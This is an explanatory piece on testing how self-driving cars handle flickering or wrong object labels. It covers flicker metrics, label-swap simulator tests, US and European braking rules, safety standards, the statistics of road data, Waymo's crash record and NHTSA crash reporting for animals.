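Legislators are better placed to set the limits: a maximum risk to people outside the car, a ban on ranking lives by personal features, and a requirement to count injuries from needless braking. Regulators could turn those limits into numbers and let companies choose how to meet them. The law needs to be specific, because if it only demands "appropriate" caution, an engineer still has to decide what that means in code. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving recommends that an independent body review guidance on how to programme the cars, and that the guidance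 be public.

Regulators may lack the expertise to set these weights well, and weights fixed in law could become outdated as cars improve. Regulators could start by requiring each company to publish the weights it uses. If a company's system has no explicit weights, the company could instead publish how much its cars slow and how much room they leave for different road users. Pedestrians could then at least find out how much risk a company had decided they should bear.

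## How can the handling of doubtful labels be tested?

Even if companies published the weights they give to different harms, outsiders would still need to check what a car does when a label is doubtful. Average detection accuracy is a poor guide to this because it counts every reading equally. Suppose two detectors each follow a pedestrian for five seconds at ten readings a second, and each labels her correctly in 45 of the 50 readings, an accuracy of 90%. Detector A makes its five errors when she is 90 metres away, while detector B makes them all in a row when she is 25 metres away and the car needs to brake.

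### Better measures

A simple measure of flicker is the number of label changes per second. The system's label for Elaine Herzberg changed at least seven times in the 5.4 seconds covered by the investigators' timeline, or about 1.3 times a second. Switching between "van" and "truck" hardly matters, so testers should separately count changes between labels for people and other labels.

Testers can also measure the time from first detection until the label stops changing. For Herzberg this took 4.4 seconds, which left 1.2 seconds before impact. Software that always labelled pedestrians as vehicles would do very well on this measure, so testers should also record whether the final label was right.

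A test can also weight each error by the harm it could do. In this invented example, the weights match the penalties used earlier for a person and a plastic bag.

| Error | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van labelled as a truck | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Bag labelled as a person | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Person labelled as a bag | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Total errors | – | 40 | 20 |
| Weighted total | – | 1,045 | 5,050 |

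Detector B makes half as many errors but has almost five times the weighted total. The result depends on the weights, so testers should publish them with the score.

Testers need to check calibration separately for each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 upright objects get a score of 0.8 for "pedestrian", and 950 of them are more than 1.3 metres tall. If 81% of the tall objects and 60% of the short ones are pedestrians, the overall share is 80% and the calibration looks perfect. Yet the score is far too high for the short objects, the group that includes most small children. Testers have to define groups by something they can measure for every object, including bollards mistaken for children, so they can use height but not age. Results for small groups are also imprecise. With only 50 short objects, the 60% figure could be 14 percentage points too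 high or too low.

The most direct measure is how much a wrong label changes the car's plan. Testers run the planner twice on the same scene, once with a pedestrian labeled correctly and once with the wrong label, and compare when the car brakes and how close it comes to the pedestrian. They also need to check that the plan is safe when the label is right, because a car that ignored pedestrians would show no change between the two runs.

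### Recordings, tracks, simulators and silent running

The cheapest method is to run new software on old sensor recordings. Engineers can replay a real crash or near miss exactly, and compare thousands of the software's labels with labels chosen by people. Those people should not see the software's labels first, as in the eagle study in California.

A recording does not change in response to the software's decisions. Shah and colleagues point out that replaying a recording puts the car back in its recorded position at every step, which hides how one bad decision leads to another. If the new software braked at 7 m/s² for two seconds, the car would be 14 metres behind its recorded position, and its sensors would have a different view. Uber's re-run of the Tempe recording could therefore show when the new software would start braking, but the company had to calculate what would have happened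 after that.

Track tests use a real car and a dummy on a moving platform. They reveal delays that a simulator may leave out, but they cover few situations, and manufacturers can tune their cars to a test they know in advance. The dummy must also resemble a person to every sensor on the car. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes tests with heated dummies, which a thermal camera can detect. Several 2024 cars passed all the daytime tests, but only a system with a thermal camera passed all the night tests. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so this result needs independent confirmation.

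In a simulator, testers can overwrite the label before it reaches the planner and repeat the scene at many speeds and error rates. This shows what an error would do, but not how often the real classifier makes it. Invented errors may also be too simple, since a real misclassification often comes with a wrong size or position. If the system is a single network with no separate label to overwrite, testers can edit the images or lidar data instead, though it is harder to change an object's appearance without changing anything else.

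In silent running, the software receives live sensor data and plans a path while a human drives. Engineers record the moments when the software's plan differs from what the driver does, such as when the driver brakes for a man with a handcart and the software would have kept going. This is a good way to find unusual road users without exposing them to the software's mistakes. But it cannot show how other people would have reacted to the software's driving, and a careful driver may keep the car out of situations where the software would perform poorly. It also cannot flag cases where both the driver and the software miss someone, because there is no difference to record.

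### A test with a flickering label

Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and first detects a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to one side of its centre line. She walks at 1.5 metres per second to the middle of the car's path and stops there. The car is two metres wide, so she enters its path after about 2.3 seconds.

The testers keep the pedestrian's movement and the sensor data the same in every run, and switch her label between "pedestrian" and "other" at a set rate. They try two simple planners, which both need half a second of tracking history to forecast that she will cross and brake for anything already in the car's path. One planner keeps the history when the label changes, while the other clears it, as Uber's software did, and releases the brakes until it has a new forecast.

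The table gives results for the planner that clears the history, assuming the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s² as soon as the planner applies them.

| Label changes per second | First braking after detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 seconds | Stops 21 metres short |
| 1 | 0.5 seconds | Stops 9 metres short |
| 1.5 | 0.5 seconds | Hits her at 13 mph |
| 3 | 2.3 seconds | Hits her at 33 mph |

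The planner that keeps the history stops 21 metres short at every rate.

When the label changes once per second, the car that clears the history brakes for half a second, coasts for half a second and brakes again. At three changes per second, no label lasts long enough for a forecast, so the car brakes only when she enters its path, 13.3 metres ahead. It then hits her at √(20² − 2 × 7 × 13.3), or about 14.6 metres per second.

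The car first brakes at the same moment in the first three rows, so a test that measured only braking onset would miss the difference between a safe stop and a collision. A test that measured only impact speed would also miss something, because the speed is zero in the first two rows even though flicker has used up more than half the safety margin by the second. The outcome also depends on what the pedestrian does. If she had kept walking, the car would have narrowly missed her at 1.5 changes per second but still hit her at three.

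Testers have to define braking onset carefully. The US rule on automatic braking defines it as the moment the car's deceleration reaches 0.15 g, or about 1.5 m/s². In the Cruise crash, according to Koopman's timeline, the software predicted a collision 0.37 seconds after the woman landed in the car's lane and sent a braking command 0.16 seconds after that. The car did not brake harder than 0.5 g until after the impact. Recording each of these times shows whether the delay came from the forecast, the planner or the brakes.

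A full test would run the company's own planner hundreds of times at each rate, with the label changing at random moments, and report the worst results as well as the average. If the planner uses a full list of probabilities, the testers should make those flicker too, for example between 60% and 40% for "pedestrian". The pass mark can be strict because nothing about the pedestrian changes between runs, so flicker should barely affect when or how hard the car brakes.

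### Swapping only the label

Flicker tests can miss a label that is wrong but steady. To check for this, testers repeat the same crossing with a different fixed label each time. The person's position, size, speed and tracking history stay the same, so any change in the car's behaviour must come from the label.

A system can reasonably act differently when the label changes if the new label adds information about what the thing will do, or how much a collision would hurt it, beyond what its size and movement already show.

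| New label | Change that would be justified |
|---|---|
| Child | Slow down earlier, because a child may start to run |
| Wheelchair user | Allow more time to cross |
| Bicycle | Very little, because the tracking history shows something crossing |
| Unknown | No reduction in braking |
| Plastic bag | Less braking, if the label is reliable |

The bicycle label is the most useful one for comparison with the Tempe crash. In the earlier example, hard braking was justified even for a bicycle with the pedestrian's tracking history, because it was likely enough to enter the car's path. If the car drives on when the label is "bicycle", its planner is giving the label too much weight.

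Testers can also change the label probabilities in small steps. If the car brakes hard at 51% for "pedestrian" and drives on at 49%, it is probably acting on only the most likely label. A planner that minimised expected harm would start braking at a much lower probability.

A car can pass all these tests and still fail as the Cruise car did, because the dragging resulted from an error about where the woman was. Besides changing labels, testers need to shift objects' reported positions and make tracks disappear.

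### What the US braking rule requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets requirements for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires these vehicles to brake for pedestrians at any speed between about 6 and 45 mph. In the track tests below, the vehicle must not touch the pedestrian dummy.

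| Dummy | What it does | Car's speed (mph) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Crosses from the right at walking pace | 6–37 | Day and dark |
| Adult | Crosses from the left at 5 mph | 6–37 | Day |
| Child | Crosses from behind two parked cars | 6–31 | Day |
| Adult | Stands with its back to the car | 6–34 | Day and dark |
| Adult | Walks ahead of the car in the same direction | 6–40 | Day and dark |

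The car also undergoes two tests for false alarms, both at 50 mph. In one, it drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either test.

A strength of these tests is that they measure the outcome, so a car that hits the dummy fails even if it labelled it correctly. But they take place on a dry road in clear weather with clean sensors, and the rule has no pedestrian tests with a cyclist, a wheelchair user, an animal or a person pushing something. None of the tests in the dark uses the child dummy. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at night, with a bicycle, in front of a car travelling at nearly 45 mph. The rule requires the brakes to work at that speed, but none of its tests combines those conditions.

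FMVSS 127 generally bars manufacturers from letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. One exception allows the braking system to deactivate when another vehicle system would interfere with it. That exception might still permit an arrangement like Uber's in Tempe, which disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

The rule dates from May 2024 but is not yet compulsory, and most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal on 24 November 2026 to move that date to September 2031. The extension will take effect only if the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA says preliminary tests of 2025 models showed trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it is asking for data on false alarms.

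*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that NHTSA originally estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, and that a court challenge by the car industry was on hold as of April. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the extension "an unnecessary delay". More time may be reasonable if cars that meet the rule would otherwise brake needlessly and cause crashes. But the weakness at night is a reason for urgency, since people are already walking in front of these cars in the dark. NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for the tests that cars already pass and delay only the rest.

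### Euro NCAP and the safety standards

Euro NCAP is a European programme that rates the safety of new cars for buyers. Its braking tests cover adult and child pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, a wider range of road users than the US rule, FMVSS 127, covers. Its 2026 protocols also vary the standard scenarios, which makes it harder to tune a car to one exact test. But manufacturers can still sell a car that gets a poor rating. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, notes that the US rule tests at higher speeds and requires cars to avoid contact.

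Both programmes test the whole car's behaviour without inspecting its labels. Three other documents deal more directly with how developers should handle perception errors.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. The Cruise dragging seems to fit, since Koopman notes that the company's own investigation identified no hardware or software failure. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a person pushing an unusual load. They test the system under those conditions, search for conditions they have not thought of, and reduce the remaining risk to a level they have defined as acceptable.

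UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It also calls for measurements that show whether the argument still holds on the road. For example, a company might argue that its cars rarely change the label of a pedestrian within 30 metres, then track how often they do.

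ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including training and test data, known weaknesses in a model's output, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready.

US law does not require companies to follow any of the three standards, and none of them sets a maximum rate of label changes or a pass mark for a label-swap test. This flexibility makes sense because designs range from modular systems to single networks, but it also lets a company follow the process with weak targets. A company's claim to meet a standard therefore means little unless it also publishes its targets and results.

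Federal tests for driverless behaviour may eventually fill part of this gap. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US government was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. A flicker test would suit such a rule because it is repeatable and gives a measurable result, though regulators would need access to the software to run it.

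### What road data can show

Road data include situations that no tester thought of, but rare failures take a very long time to appear. If an event happens independently at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

Setting this to 5% gives r = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. So if no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about three events per n miles.

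US drivers kill a pedestrian roughly once every 450 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, a company would need about 1.35 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Driving 270 million miles without one would show, with the same confidence, only that the fleet's rate was below one death per 90 million miles. The national rate includes many roads where robotaxis do not drive, so a fair comparison would need a local rate.

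Safety around rare kinds of road user is even harder to test. If a fleet meets someone pushing a handcart once every 100,000 miles, it will have about 2,700 such encounters in 270 million miles. Even if none of them ends in a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about one per 900 encounters. That rate would be alarming for anyone who pushes a handcart to work every day.

If a company changes how its cars classify people, earlier miles are also weaker evidence about the new version. If the new version then drives six million miles without an event, the upper bound on its event rate from those miles alone is one in two million miles. Passing a few track tests is also weak evidence, because a car with a 45% chance of hitting the dummy in each run would still pass five runs in a row about 5% of the time.

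### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now has enough miles to give a clear result for common crashes. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the company found its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reported the same reduction in November. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

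Independent research also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) attributes the study to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The 68% reduction may differ from Waymo's own figure, which covers only crashes that caused an injury.

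Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The exact percentages therefore deserve caution, but only very large errors in matching the data would erase a gap of this size.

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people overall than human drivers do, and the result for pedestrians suggests that the cars do not often hit people they have misclassified. But the record does not show how the cars handle rare misclassifications. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. If a labelling fault caused five more injury crashes, all injuring wheelchair users, the reduction would fall only from 82.0% to 81.5%, even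 though the fault might have made the cars more dangerous than human drivers for wheelchair users.

Injury counts also leave out many failures. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses both before and after the software correction, but the company reported no collisions. To find such problems, investigators need records of near misses and traffic violations, and of the labels and plans that led to them.

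### Do US crash reports cover animals?

Crash-reporting rules cover some collisions with animals, but only indirectly. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It defines a crash as an impact with "another road user" or property that results in damage, injury or death. Its examples of road users are vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and it never mentions animals.

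A company must report a crash within five days if its car hits a "vulnerable road user", but the order defines this as a person. Other crashes that must be reported within five days include those in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag opens or, for driverless systems, a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes involving driverless systems go into a monthly report if they cause property damage, even below $1,000 if no other vehicle was involved or the car struck another vehicle or an object.

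US law generally treats pets as property, so killing a dog could count as property damage. That may be one reason Waymo has reported collisions with dogs and with KitKat. A collision with a deer might also lead to a report if it damages the car. But the order does not clearly require a report when a car runs over a raccoon or a pigeon without damaging anything, and it requires none when a car mislabels an animal and narrowly misses it.

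Researchers therefore cannot use these reports to calculate how often automated cars hit animals, let alone how often they misidentify them. NHTSA could partly fix this by adding animals to the definition of a crash and asking whether the software detected the animal, what label it assigned and whether the car braked. A minimum size, such as that of a cat, would keep the burden low and avoid pointless reports about insects and small birds.
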